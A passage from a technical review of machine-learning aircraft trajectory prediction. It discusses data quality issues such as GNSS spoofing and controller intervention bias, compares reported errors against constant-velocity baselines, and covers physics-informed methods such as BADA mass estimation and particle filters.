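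Most researchers interpolate the track to get positions at regular intervals, which can introduce false positions. If an aircraft flying at 240 knots makes a 90-degree turn during a 60-second gap in the data, a straight line across the gap passes up to 1.4 nautical miles inside the real corner. The model is then trained on a path the aircraft never flew.

Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation cause a different kind of fault, because an aircraft usually broadcasts the position calculated by its own satellite receiver. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, so the aircraft broadcasts either no position or one with a code that marks it as unreliable. Spoofing replaces the real signals with counterfeit ones, so the receiver calculates a false position, which the aircraft may broadcast as reliable. The pressure altitude stays correct because it comes from a different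 sensor.

A sudden false jump in an aircraft's reported position is easy to detect, because moving 10 miles in three seconds would require a speed of 12,000 knots. A slow drift is harder to detect. A false sideways movement of 20 knots looks like a slight turn, but it puts the reported position 10 miles off after half an hour. Researchers could find the error by comparing the track with radar, but not if they have only ADS-B data. The filters that Petit and colleagues describe remove ground traffic and impossible altitudes but do not check for horizontal jumps. That probably matters little around San Francisco, but it would matter near a war zone, where interference is common.

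A predictor in live use has the same problem, and if it was trained only on clean data, its training included no examples of interference.

### How much data is enough?

Petit and colleagues trained FlowATC and a comparable diffusion model in three sizes on the same 12 days of traffic. The table gives the average displacement error over about two minutes.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Closest of 20 paths (m) | Single path (m) |
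|---|---|---|---|
| FlowATC | 1.5 | 391 | 1,314 |
| FlowATC | 7.1 | 306 | 996 |
| FlowATC | 20.7 | 307 | 903 |
| Diffusion | 1.5 | 460 | 1,371 |
| Diffusion | 7.1 | 413 | 1,174 |
| Diffusion | 20.7 | 344 | 1,052 |

FlowATC's best-of-20 error stopped improving at 7.1 million parameters. Petit and colleagues suggest that at this size the model had learned all it could from the 12 days of data, and that further improvement was limited by the data rather than the model's size.

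This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, because they varied the size of the model and not the number of days of recordings. FlowATC's single-path error still fell by 9% between the two larger sizes, and the diffusion model improved on both measures with the same recordings. They also trained each model only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between training runs. A direct test would train the same model on three, six, 12 and 24 days of recordings and see where the error levels off.

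The dataset is also smaller than its 1.35 million windows make it seem, because the windows overlap heavily. Without overlap, the 21.5 million reports would fill at most 250,000 windows, and many of those would show similar flights on the same routes. Wind direction largely determines which runways are in use, so 12 days in April may leave out entire traffic patterns. The test flights came from the same 12 days, so the test could not reveal this gap. A few days of unusual wind could add much more to the dataset than extra days of the same weather.

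The model needs little history for each flight. Petit and colleagues shortened the observed track by replacing the oldest reports with copies of the earliest one they kept. Keeping 21 of the 43 reports, or about one minute, raised the final error of the closest of five predicted paths by less than 5%. Below 15 reports the error rose sharply, and with two it was 2.6 times as large. A short history may itself add less error than this, because the model was not trained on tracks with repeated reports. An aircraft that has just come into range could therefore get a useful forecast after about a minute.

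Sparser reports are a bigger problem. Petit and colleagues trained separate versions of the largest model on every 2nd, 4th and 8th report, and the best-of-20 average error rose by 5%, 15% and 44% respectively. With every 8th report, the two-minute history contained only five reports, about 20 seconds apart. A radar that updates every four seconds should therefore be frequent enough for this kind of model, but a feed with a report every 20 seconds would lose much of the detail about how a turn begins.

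### New routes and airports

A model that fits its training area well can still fail elsewhere. Schimpf and colleagues trained three recurrent networks on flights along five US routes during two weeks in January 2019, then tested them on a sixth route, from Chicago to New York. The networks predicted the whole flight from the flight plan and data on the height of storm clouds.

On the familiar routes, all three networks had a mean horizontal error of 40 to 42 nautical miles. On the new route, a flight of about two hours, their mean errors rose to 71, 137 and 271 nautical miles. Mean vertical errors rose from about 1,200 feet to between 3,200 and 6,200 feet. Flights on the new route crossed the same part of the country in the same two weeks as those on the familiar routes, so Schimpf and colleagues ruled out unfamiliar weather as the cause. They concluded that the networks had learned small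 corrections to the flight plans in their training data.

This is the source of the 70 to 500% increase in error on unseen routes that *The Evolution and Taxonomy of Deep Learning Models for Aircraft Trajectory Prediction* reports. The range is roughly right, since the horizontal increases were 69%, 239% and 546%. But it comes from a single unseen route and from models that were already 40 miles off on familiar ones, so it is a poor guide to how much a two-minute forecast would worsen at a new airport.

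Training on more routes reduced the average error but not the largest errors. In an earlier comparison, one of the networks had a mean error of 64 miles on flights between New York and Los Angeles when trained on that route alone. After training on all five routes, its mean error there fell to 30 miles, but the standard deviation rose from 27 to 68 miles. Most flights must have been much closer to the forecast and a few much further away, and those few would matter most for separation.

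A more recent approach is to train a model where data are plentiful, then adapt it with a small amount of local data. Larsen, Ruocco and colleagues did this in *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025), using about 19,000 landings at Zürich and 20,000 at Dublin. Their models generate realistic landing paths for simulations rather than forecasting particular flights, but forecasting models have a similar need for local data. The researchers used direction, speed, altitude and elapsed time instead of latitude and longitude to keep the models from memorising Zürich's geography.

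The result was measured with dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two paths after stretching them in time to line them up. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Training | Diffusion | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|
| Zürich only | 118.2 | 37.5 |
| Zürich, then 5% of Dublin data | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| Zürich, then 20% | 22.9 | 27.4 |
| Zürich, then 50% | 18.4 | 21.6 |
| Zürich, then 100% | 15.9 | 25.0 |
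| Dublin only, 100% | 29.1 | 26.6 |

Without any Dublin data, the diffusion model failed badly, so removing the coordinates was not enough to make it work at a new airport. With 5% of the Dublin data (at most 1,000 landings, or about three days of traffic), it did better on this measure than a model trained on Dublin alone. On a second measure, which compares the overall distribution of paths, its result was slightly worse than the Dublin-only model's when it used 5% of the data and nearly equal when it used 100%.

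However, Larsen and colleagues did not train a model from scratch on 5% of the Dublin data, so it is unclear whether the good result came mostly from the Zürich data or from Dublin's main approaches being easy to learn. Even with all the data, the models produced too few of Dublin's less common approaches from the west. A few days of recording could therefore be enough for a model to handle an airport's usual traffic, but collecting enough unusual arrivals would take much longer.

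### Conflicts that controllers have already resolved

When two aircraft are heading towards a loss of separation, a controller usually turns one of them or changes its altitude. The recording then shows the safe path that followed instead of the path that prompted the controller to act. A model trained on such recordings may learn to predict the resolution, which would hide the conflict. Better coverage would not remove this intervention bias, because it results from air traffic control working as intended.

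Let $X$ be the traffic observed so far, $Y$ the future and $a$ the controller's next instruction, which can also be no instruction. The model learns

$$p(Y\mid X) = \sum_a p(a\mid X)\,p(Y\mid X,a)$$

Conflict detection needs the forecast $p(Y\mid X, a=\text{none})$, which describes what happens if nobody acts. The more dangerous the situation, the more likely the controller was to act, so the recordings contain fewer examples of what happens without intervention.

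Suppose the training data include 100 encounters in which two aircraft were on course to pass within two miles of each other, and controllers turned one of them in 98. A well-trained model will give the straight path a probability of about 2%, so a detector that alerts when the probability of a conflict reaches 10% will give no warning. Tests on recorded flights will not expose this fault, because in those recordings an aircraft almost always turned. But if a controller starts to wait for the alert before acting, nobody will instruct the aircraft to make the turn that the model predicted.

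The bias is probably stronger in models that take in data on several aircraft. A model given data on only one aircraft has no information about others in its way, so it averages over occasions with and without a conflict. MAIFormer, which takes in several, correctly predicted that one arrival would slot in behind another, so it had in effect learned what controllers do. Predicting controllers' actions is useful for planning an arrival sequence but risky for a conflict alert.

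Several researchers have tried to reconstruct where aircraft would have flown if controllers had not intervened. In *A Catalogue of Deconfliction Actions Extracted from Historical ADS-B Data*, Gaume, Olive and colleagues combined OpenSky tracks with flight plans for 78,316 flights around Bordeaux in July and August 2022. They looked for level flights above 20,000 feet that had stopped heading towards any point on their planned route, and found 4,950 such deviations. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft would have gone on its planned route at constant speed and altitude, and how close it would have come to its nearest neighbour over up to 20 minutes. They counted the deviation as a resolved conflict if this distance was smaller than both the actual closest distance and a chosen threshold.

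In one example, the planned route would have brought two aircraft within 3.0 nautical miles of each other, below the 5-mile minimum, while the flown tracks kept them more than 5 miles apart. A straight-line forecast gave 5.9 miles and would have missed the conflict. Across all the deviations, a quarter of the predicted closest distances were 5.1 miles or less, compared with 7.7 miles or less in the flown tracks. Gaume (2025) continued this work in a doctoral thesis, *Extracting Lateral Deconfliction Manoeuvres and Uncertainty Parameters*.

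Aircraft can deviate from their planned routes for reasons other than avoiding a conflict. *Statistical characterization of deviations from planned flight trajectories in air traffic management* (2016) found that in German airspace, a larger share of flights deviated from their plans at night, when there was less traffic. If controllers had mainly been resolving conflicts, the share would be expected to be larger during the day. The study concluded that controllers usually change routes to shorten flights. Gaume and colleagues reduce the risk of mistaking these changes for conflict resolutions by ignoring shortcuts to later points on the planned route, but their method still depends on a guess about what the aircraft would otherwise have done. It also covers only sideways manoeuvres, so it misses conflicts that controllers resolved by changing an aircraft's altitude.

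Other methods differ mainly in what they compare with the flown track. Kwon, in *Detecting air traffic controller interventions in recorded air transportation system data*, used simulated flights without interventions for the airspace around Cleveland. Olive, Grignard and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Controllers’ Actions in Past Mode S Data by Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection*, trained a network to compress and reconstruct tracks, so that a poor reconstruction suggests an unusual manoeuvre. All these studies look for past interventions, and none measures how many conflicts a trained predictor misses because of the bias. To find out, researchers could train one model on the flown tracks and another on the reconstructed ones, then count the alerts each one misses.

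An automated system can also avoid the problem by making its assumption explicit. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, which simulates every aircraft's current plan and also what each would do if radio contact were lost. It flags a pair if the aircraft would lose separation in either case. If its training data included clearances, a learned predictor could similarly forecast each flight on the assumption that no new instruction follows.

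### Near misses and emergencies

Some dangerous situations remain in the recordings because the controller acted too late or not at all. They are rare because several layers of protection have to fail first. If there were one loss of separation per 10,000 flights, a rate invented for illustration, a dataset the size of Sweden's would contain 17. A test set made up of 5% of the flights would contain about one on average, which is far too few to measure how well a model predicts them.

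Those 17 flights would also have almost no influence on training, because they make up only 0.01% of the total. A model could predict all of them wrongly with no visible effect on its published accuracy. Emergencies are harder still to predict, because they differ so much from one another. Examples of engine failure after take-off do little to help a model predict a rapid descent after a loss of cabin pressure.

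Data cleaning can remove some of the few examples of dangerous events. Gaume and colleagues discarded points with abnormal altitudes, directions, climb rates or speeds. This is a sensible way to remove faulty reports, but it could also remove an emergency descent, which has an abnormal vertical speed. Cleaning can also miss faulty reports that look like dangerous events. The smallest recorded distance in their results is 0.28 nautical miles between two aircraft at similar altitudes, which could be a very serious incident or a wrong position. Someone would have to check it against radar or an incident report before using it as an example of a near miss.

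Simulation can supply as many rare events as researchers want. Six of the 46 studies in *The Evolution and Taxonomy of Deep Learning Models for Aircraft Trajectory Prediction* used simulated data, some of it from air-combat games. Simulated tracks are free of noise but leave out much of the complexity of real operations. Researchers can also alter real recordings, for example by shifting one flight in time so that it meets another. The resulting tracks are realistic up to the moment of conflict, but they cannot show how the crews and controllers would have reacted, because no conflict occurred in the original recording.

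## How accurate are learned predictions for crewed aircraft?

In a recent test in the busy airspace around San Francisco, the best learned model's two-minute predictions were off by a little over one nautical mile on average, compared with almost two miles for a baseline that assumes constant velocity. In a test at higher altitudes, predicting one minute ahead, both errors were under a fifth of a mile. The benefit of learning therefore depends on what the aircraft is doing and how far ahead the model predicts. Many studies don't measure this benefit because they compare learned models only with each other.

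### Two minutes ahead near San Francisco

Petit and colleagues tested FlowATC on 63,016 windows. The last predicted position was about 128 seconds ahead on average. They compared FlowATC with the constant-velocity baseline and an LSTM with 1.5 million parameters, the same number as the smallest FlowATC. The table gives the mean horizontal error at the last position (FDE).

| Forecast | Metres | Nautical miles | Change from baseline |
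|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 3,480 | 1.88 | |
| LSTM, 1.5 million parameters | 2,749 | 1.48 | −21% |
| FlowATC, 1.5 million, one sample | 3,148 | 1.70 | −10% |
| FlowATC, 7.1 million, one sample | 2,420 | 1.31 | −30% |
| FlowATC, 20.7 million, one sample | 2,157 | 1.16 | −38% |
| FlowATC, 7.1 million, closest of 20 | 569 | 0.31 | not comparable |

The LSTM's advantage appears late in the forecast. Its error averaged over the whole two minutes (ADE) was 1,305 m, only 3% below the baseline's 1,344 m. Petit and colleagues explain that aircraft fly nearly straight for most of that time, and that the LSTM's advantage comes from curving its forecasts towards the usual approach paths. At the first predicted position, about three seconds ahead, the LSTM's error was 94 m (309 feet), compared with 56 m (184 feet) for the baseline. Petit and colleagues suspect a design flaw, because the LSTM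 did not directly receive the time between the last report and the first prediction.

A single sample from the smallest FlowATC was less accurate than the LSTM, but this does not mean that FlowATC had learned less. An LSTM trained on squared error aims for the conditional mean $m$, while FlowATC draws one possible future. Suppose it had learned the true distribution perfectly, so that its sample $Y'$ and the true future $Y$ are independent draws from the same distribution. Then

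$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Y'-Y\rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-m\rVert^2$$

The root-mean-square error of a sample from a perfect model is therefore 41% larger than that of the conditional mean. The largest FlowATC beat the LSTM despite this disadvantage, but it has almost 14 times as many parameters, and Petit and colleagues did not test an LSTM of that size. Averaging several of FlowATC's samples could lower its mean error of 2,157 m and would never raise it, because the average position is never farther from the true position than the samples are on average. However, the averaged path might not match any real route.

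Errors vary widely around these means. The standard errors that Petit and colleagues report imply a standard deviation across windows of about 4,800 m for the baseline and 3,600 m for the largest FlowATC, each larger than its mean. Since a distance cannot be negative, many errors must be well below the mean and a few far above it.

Learning helped more with altitude. After two minutes, the baseline's average altitude error was 249 m (816 feet) and the LSTM's was 152 m (498 feet), or 39% less. One sample from the smallest FlowATC was off by 187 m (613 feet). Over two minutes, altitude depends mainly on whether the aircraft levels off, climbs or descends, and a model trained on many departures can learn where they usually level off. But the LSTM's average error is still about half the usual vertical separation minimum of 1,000 feet. The LSTM may also predict an altitude between two likely levels.

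### What a controller would see

FlowATC's error of 569 m (0.31 nautical miles) is for the closest of 20 sampled paths. A controller using a live forecast would see all 20, and FlowATC does not rank them. A path picked at random was off by 2,420 m on average, more than four times as much.

Suppose a model can only narrow an aircraft's future position to somewhere along a ten-mile line, and it spaces 20 predicted positions evenly along that line, half a mile apart. One of them will always be within a quarter of a mile of the aircraft's actual position, so the best-of-20 error will be small. But the controller still does not know whether a second aircraft halfway along the line is in danger.

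Comparing the lowest error among several predicted paths with the baseline's error is also unfair, because the baseline predicts only one path. On the airport data used for ASCENT, Prutsch and colleagues list a final error of 0.26 km for the closest of 20 paths next to 4.16 km for a single constant-velocity path.

Petit and colleagues drew 40 test windows at random and found that in two of them, all 20 paths sampled from the largest FlowATC model missed the actual outcome. The full set of sampled paths could still help estimate the probability of a conflict if the model is well calibrated.

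### One minute ahead at higher altitudes

Figuet and colleagues applied flow matching to smoother traffic, using a month of ADS-B data from flights above about 19,500 feet over Switzerland. Their model predicted the next 60 seconds of flight from the previous 60, and they averaged its sampled paths to get a single forecast. The table shows the forecast's three-dimensional error after 60 seconds on 512 test windows.

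| Forecast | Mean error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 320 m (0.17 NM) | just under 800 m (0.43 NM) |
| Flow matching, average path | 220 m (0.12 NM) | about 500 m (0.27 NM) |

The model reduced the mean error by 31% and the root-mean-square error by almost 40%. The second measure gives more weight to large errors, so the model evidently improved the worst forecasts somewhat more than the typical ones. The average reduction of 100 m is about 1% of the 5-mile en-route separation minimum. This figure is imprecise because the test set is small; the two measures together imply standard errors of roughly 20 m for the model's mean error and 30 m for the baseline's. The closest sampled path stayed within 50 m on average, but this figure has the same drawback as FlowATC's best-of-20 figure.

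The Swiss test used half the look-ahead time of the San Francisco test, but this explains only part of the difference in error. Under steady acceleration or at the start of a steady turn, the baseline's error grows with the square of the look-ahead time. If the Swiss baseline error of 320 m grew this way, it would be about 1,460 m after 128 seconds. The baseline error near San Francisco was 3,480 m, more than twice as large, even though aircraft fly more slowly there.

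In *Reviews and Responses for Generative Short-Term Aircraft Trajectory Prediction*, two reviewers considered constant velocity a weak baseline. Figuet, Krauth and Barry kept it because existing safety nets make much the same assumption, and they left comparisons with other learned models to future work. Their result is therefore evidence that a learned model can improve on straight-line extrapolation at these altitudes, but it does not show that flow matching is better than a simpler network.

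### From two minutes to two hours ahead

Petit and colleagues used FlowATC to predict positions up to six minutes ahead, beyond the two minutes in its training windows, with mixed results. When they scored a single path from each model, the CVAE became more accurate than the smallest FlowATC after about 200 seconds, but FlowATC remained more accurate when they scored the closest of five or more paths.

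Longer forecasts usually come from models built for the purpose, though "long-term" can mean only 150 seconds, as it does in *Multi-Route Aircraft Trajectory Prediction Using Temporal Fusion Transformers* (Silvestre, Mielgo and colleagues, 2024). Silvestre and colleagues trained a single model, which combines attention and an LSTM, on flights to Madrid from 40 European airports. Within 80 nautical miles of Madrid, the model's mean errors were 0.0091 degrees of latitude and 0.0104 degrees of longitude.

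At Madrid's latitude, these are about 0.55 and 0.47 nautical miles (1,010 and 880 m), so the mean horizontal error over the 150 seconds is between 0.7 and 1.0 miles. That is no better than the constant-velocity baseline near San Francisco, which had an average error of 0.73 miles over about two minutes. The comparison is rough because the traffic differs, but Silvestre and colleagues did not run the baseline at Madrid, so they cannot show that their network improved on it. For whole flights, the mean altitude error rose from 100 feet (30 m) after 15 seconds to 281 feet (86 m) after 150. The horizontal error for whole flights is unclear because the paper gives the mean longitude error as both 0.0170 and 0.0574 degrees.

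In an earlier study, *Short-Term Trajectory Prediction Using Generative Machine Learning Methods*, Le, Tran and colleagues (2020) predicted flight paths five and ten minutes ahead. They used two weeks of flights through an en-route sector that feeds traffic to Singapore, and sorted past flights into eight groups by the shape of their paths. For a new flight, a program predicted the group correctly about 90% of the time from details such as the entry point, airline callsign and destination. A random forest, which averages the output of many decision trees, then predicted the path in 30-second steps.

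For southbound flights, the average horizontal error was 1.06 nautical miles (1.96 km) over five minutes and 1.69 nautical miles (3.13 km) over ten. Guo and colleagues' whole-sequence transformer had a similar average error over five minutes, 2.01 km, on other traffic. Le and colleagues removed flights in holding patterns, which are among the hardest to predict, and gave no simple baseline for comparison. Flights crossed the sector in about seven minutes on average, so the ten-minute figure probably has little relevance to most of them.

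Arrival-time forecasts, which controllers need for sequencing, reach further ahead. In *A deep learning-based approach for predicting in-flight estimated time of arrival*, Silvestre, Martínez-Prieto and colleagues (2024) trained an LSTM on flights to Madrid from January to September 2022. They compared it with gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and tested both on other flights from those months and on flights from October. The table gives the mean error in seconds.

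| Minutes before landing | LSTM, same months | Gradient boosting, same months | LSTM, October | Gradient boosting, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 94 | 153 | 101 | 143 |
| 30 | 144 | 189 | 170 | 191 |
| 60 | 174 | 209 | 215 | 226 |
| 90 | 205 | 254 | 286 | 290 |
| 120 | 264 | 298 | 337 | 384 |

Aircraft approaching at 140 knots and spaced 3 miles apart land 77 seconds apart. The LSTM's average error was therefore more than one place in such a landing sequence even 15 minutes out, and more than two places an hour out.

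An hour before landing, the LSTM was 35 seconds more accurate than gradient boosting on flights from the training months, but only 11 seconds more accurate on the October flights. The comparison favoured the LSTM because it received the previous 32 minutes of each flight, while gradient boosting received only the latest report. Neither model is a simple baseline, such as dividing the remaining distance by the current speed. Silvestre and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison with an operational system, in which Kern and colleagues' random forests had a mean error 42.7% lower than the FAA system's arrival estimates.

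Training on many routes improved accuracy. For flights from Frankfurt, the model trained on all 40 routes had a mean error of 136 seconds, compared with 223 seconds for one trained only on Frankfurt flights. Flights from different airports merge on the way to Madrid, so each route adds examples of the part they share.

*Efficient Real-Time Aircraft ETA Prediction via Feature Tokenization Transformer* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model built for speed, which calculates arrival times for 40 aircraft in 51.7 microseconds. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025) considers several aircraft together and estimates the probabilities of different landing times. *Handling Weather Uncertainty in Air Traffic Prediction through an Inverse Approach* (2025) forecasts positions up to 60 minutes ahead in bad weather and reports lower errors than FlightBERT, the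 predecessor of FlightBERT++.

The weather study gives its errors as percentages of the coordinates, which makes them hard to interpret. A 1% error in latitude is 24 nautical miles at 40 degrees north but only 6 at 10 degrees north. A low percentage can therefore correspond to an error several times the separation minimum.

### On the ground

At an airport, an aircraft can stand still, taxi slowly or accelerate down a runway, all within a minute. In *DESCENT*, Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026) present a model of the same name that predicts these movements. They tested it on Amelia-10, a set of recordings from ten US airports. The model uses 10 seconds of movement to predict four possible paths over the next 50 seconds, and its error is calculated only for the path closest to the one the aircraft took.

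Their comparison was with Amelia-TF, the model published with the data. In each scene, they tested the aircraft or vehicle that the dataset rated most critical, which favours those near possible conflict points over those standing still. Averaged over eight airports, the final error was:

| Look-ahead time | Amelia-TF | DESCENT |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 19 m (63 feet) | 16 m (52 feet) |
| 50 seconds | 105 m (346 feet) | 67 m (219 feet) |

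At 50 seconds, DESCENT's error was about 0.04 nautical miles. The improvement was largest at Anchorage, where the error fell from 170 m to 67 m. At 20 seconds, the two models had similar errors, and DESCENT was slightly worse at three of the eight airports.

Most of the long-range gain seems to come from how DESCENT uses the airport map. It follows the network of taxiways and runways to find the parts the aircraft could reach, and includes any reachable runway in full. In a test at Boston, San Francisco and Anchorage, the final error was 63 m with this method, compared with 92 m when Prutsch and colleagues supplied everything within 300 m of the aircraft and 141 m when they supplied only the 50 nearest map segments. The two alternatives can leave out the far end of a runway, which an aircraft may reach within 50 seconds of starting its take-off.

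Prutsch and colleagues did not include a constant-velocity baseline, so the gain over a simple forecast is unknown. The gain probably varies widely between situations. The baseline is exactly right for an aircraft that stays parked, but if an aircraft waiting on the runway starts to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the baseline is wrong by 400 m (1,300 feet) after 20 seconds.

### Where learning helps most and least

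Learning can help most where many aircraft make the same manoeuvre in the same place. Petit and colleagues identified 28 points where Bay Area traffic divides and found 2,329 test flights passing through them. Only 33% continued straight, so a straight-line forecast was wrong for most of the others. FlowATC's samples went straight at nearly the same rate, 32%. Neither Petit and colleagues nor Figuet and colleagues report separate errors for straight flight and for turns, so the exact gain in each is uncertain.

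Level-offs and descents also follow patterns that a straight-line prediction misses. In a test on UK descents, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) reports a mean error in descent rate of 566 feet per minute for a learned model, against 1,009 for BADA, a standard aircraft performance model. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (2026) finds that predictors that update during a climb or descent do much better than a BADA forecast fixed at the start.

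The arrival-time results from Madrid suggest that the final approach, when aircraft are close to the airport and follow standard procedures, is also favourable for learned prediction. On flights from the training months, the LSTM's error was 39% lower than that of gradient boosting 15 minutes before landing, but only 1% lower at 150 minutes. On October flights, the LSTM's error was 8% higher than in the training months at 15 minutes, and 40% higher at 90 minutes.

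A turn in cruise is harder to learn, because a controller may have issued the clearance for it to that flight alone. At 450 knots, an aircraft that makes an immediate 30-degree turn is 3.9 nautical miles from its constant-velocity forecast position after one minute.

Learned models can improve least on the baseline in steady cruise, where even a 10-knot speed error puts the baseline's predicted position off by only a third of a nautical mile after two minutes.

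## Do physics, weather and flight plans make learned predictions better?

Physics, weather and flight plans usually improve learned predictions, though the gain depends on the aircraft and the input. In one study, flight details and weather forecasts improved climb predictions by about 20% on average. In another, adding the controller's spoken instructions as an input reduced altitude errors over five minutes by 44%. For some rare aircraft types, extra inputs made parts of the trajectory prediction worse.

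### Why climbs and descents are hard to predict

How fast an aircraft climbs depends on its mass, its thrust and the speed the crew chooses, and ground systems usually have none of these values. Many airlines treat mass and planned speeds as competitive information, according to *Machine Learning and Mass Estimation Methods for Ground-Based Aircraft Climb Prediction* (Alligier, Gianazza and Durand, 2015). Traditional predictors therefore use standard values from EUROCONTROL's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), which combines equations of motion with parameters for each aircraft type.

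BADA is based on an energy equation:

$$(T-D)\,V = m\left(g\,\frac{dh}{dt} + V\,\frac{dV}{dt}\right)$$

Here $T$ is thrust, $D$ drag, $V$ the speed through the air, $m$ the mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ the altitude. The left side is the power that remains after the engines have overcome drag. The first term on the right is the power used to climb, and the second is the power used to accelerate. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust, so the aircraft must lose height or speed.

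Solving for the rate of climb gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{(T-D)\,V}{m\,g}\,f$$

The energy share factor $f$ is the share of power that goes into gaining height rather than speed, and equals 1 if $V$ is constant. Jets usually climb at a constant calibrated airspeed, which is close to what the cockpit instrument shows. As the air gets thinner, the same calibrated airspeed means a higher $V$, so some power goes into acceleration and $f$ is below 1. Higher up, the crew switches to a constant Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound), which abruptly changes $f$ and the rate of climb.

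Suppose BADA predicts a climb of 2,000 feet per minute, but the aircraft is 10% heavier than the standard weight. With the same thrust and drag, it climbs at about 1,820 feet per minute and is about 900 feet below its forecast altitude after five minutes. The actual error would be slightly larger because a heavier aircraft also has more drag.

Real climbs vary by similar amounts. In *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data*, the time to reach about 30,000 feet had a standard deviation of 55.5 seconds across a sample of 50 Boeing 737-800 climbs. BADA gave a single forecast of 499 seconds for the climb.

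### Estimating the mass

In early work, Alligier and colleagues tried to predict the missing aircraft mass using two months of radar data from 2006 and 2007 on departures from Paris. The data didn't include the actual masses, so for each past climb they calculated the mass that made BADA's energy equation fit the later part of the climb. They then trained a gradient-boosting model to predict this mass from the preceding two and a half minutes of flight, the weather and details such as the distance to the destination. Distance is useful because aircraft on long flights carry more fuel.

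The table gives the root-mean-square altitude error, in feet, ten minutes ahead.

| Aircraft | Speeds given to BADA | Standard mass | Learned mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320 | Actual | 1,347 | 406 |
| Airbus A320 | Standard | 1,449 | 739 |
| Boeing 777-200 | Actual | 4,155 | 341 |
| Boeing 777-200 | Standard | 3,987 | 540 |
| Embraer 145 | Actual | 1,848 | 696 |
| Embraer 145 | Standard | 2,425 | 2,653 |

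The rows with standard speeds are the realistic ones, because a live system does not know an aircraft's future speeds. For the Embraer 145, the actual speeds differed from BADA's by 76 knots, compared with about 20 knots for most other types. The learned mass made its forecast slightly worse, so correcting one input may not improve a forecast if another is badly wrong.

In *Open Machine Learning Models for Actual Takeoff Weight Prediction*, Murça, Maximo and colleagues (2025) used EUROCONTROL data to build open models that predict take-off weight directly.

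### Combining BADA with learned descents

Predicting a descent accurately takes more than a better estimate of the aircraft's mass. Pilots aim to descend with the engines idling, and airline and airspace procedures strongly affect the path. In *Probabilistic Simulation of Aircraft Descent via a Hybrid Physics-Data Approach*, Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2025) calculated descents for every mass that the BADA performance model allows for a Boeing 737-800, and the recorded descents still varied more than the calculated ones.

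The researchers therefore trained a model on 116,066 descents by 13 aircraft types in UK airspace to generate profiles of drag and calibrated airspeed by altitude. BADA's equations turn each pair of profiles into a descent. The forecasts are physically plausible if the profiles are, so the software discards any profiles that fall well outside the recorded range.

BADA's error in the average time to the bottom of descent was 166 seconds across the 13 aircraft types. The three versions of the learned model had errors of between 16 and 23 seconds. These are errors in the average for each aircraft type, and individual flights differ from that average. Hodgkin and colleagues also set out to model descents that controllers had not restricted in speed or altitude, and such descents are easier to predict.

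The gain on individual flights is smaller. In the test of UK 737-800 descents mentioned earlier, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* gave BADA and a learned correction of this kind the same actual routes and clearances. The correction nearly halved the error in descent rate and reduced the mean airspeed error by 27%, from 23 to 17 knots.

### Correcting the forecast during the climb

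Radar returns gradually show how a particular aircraft is performing. In *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace*, Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026) use each return to update the aircraft's predicted trajectory. They worked with 29 days of UK data from Mode S, a form of secondary radar in which aircraft also report their airspeed and climb rate.

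First, they fitted a simple model to every climb and descent in the training data. With $x_t$ for the aircraft's altitude and airspeed at one radar return, the model predicts the next return, six seconds later:

$$x_{t+1} = \Phi_A x_t + \Phi_B$$

$\Phi_A$ contains four numbers and $\Phi_B$ contains two. An optimiser adjusts all six until the model, starting from the first return, reproduces the rest of the recorded climb or descent as closely as possible. The 737-800 alone had 16,931 training climbs, and each climb has its own model. These models run five to eight times faster than BADA, so the software can run hundreds of them for each aircraft.

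For a new flight, a particle filter finds out which of the past flights it most resembles:

1. The software draws up to 400 fitted models at random from past flights by the same aircraft type. Each model, together with its own estimate of the aircraft's altitude and airspeed, is called a particle.
2. Every particle predicts the next radar return.
3. The software moves each particle's six numbers 4% of the way towards the weighted average of all particles and adds a little random noise. This lets the filter try models that lie between those of past flights.
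4. When the actual return $y$ arrives, particle $i$, which predicted $x_i$, receives a weight proportional to $\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(y-x_i)^{\top}R^{-1}(y-x_i)\big)$. The matrix $R$ puts errors in altitude and airspeed on a common scale. Accurate particles get the largest weights.
5. If a few particles hold most of the weight, the software makes copies of those and drops many of the others. It restarts the filter if the estimated airspeed is more than 5 knots off, which can happen when the crew changes how it is climbing.
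6. The software runs a sample of particles forward to the target altitude. Their average is the forecast.

The filter needs several returns before its estimates improve much. If two aircraft climb from the same altitude at 1,800 and 2,000 feet per minute, they are only 20 feet apart after six seconds, which is less than the smallest change that the most precise altitude reports can show. After a minute they are 200 feet apart.

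Pepper and colleagues compared the filter with three benchmarks. The first calculated a BADA forecast once, at the start. The second restarted BADA from the latest measured altitude at every radar return. The third used a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, to smooth the climb rate and airspeed, then held both constant for the forecast. The table gives the mean error in the predicted time to the top of climb or bottom of descent.

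| Method | Climb (seconds) | Descent (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| BADA, calculated once | 95.6 | 112.2 |
| BADA, restarted at each return | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Kalman filter | 9.7 | 18.6 |
| Particle filter | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Pepper and colleagues report improvements of 46.3% in climb and 64.7% in descent over the best benchmark. Both percentages are relative to the Kalman filter, but restarted BADA was the better benchmark in descent, and the improvement over it was 34%.

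The averages also include easy forecasts made just before the aircraft levelled off, so a forecast made early in the climb is probably less accurate than the table suggests. Errors in the distance flown were larger, at 3.9 nautical miles in climb and 4.3 in descent. An aircraft at 450 knots covers only about 0.6 nautical miles in five seconds, so most of the distance error presumably comes from the predicted airspeed.

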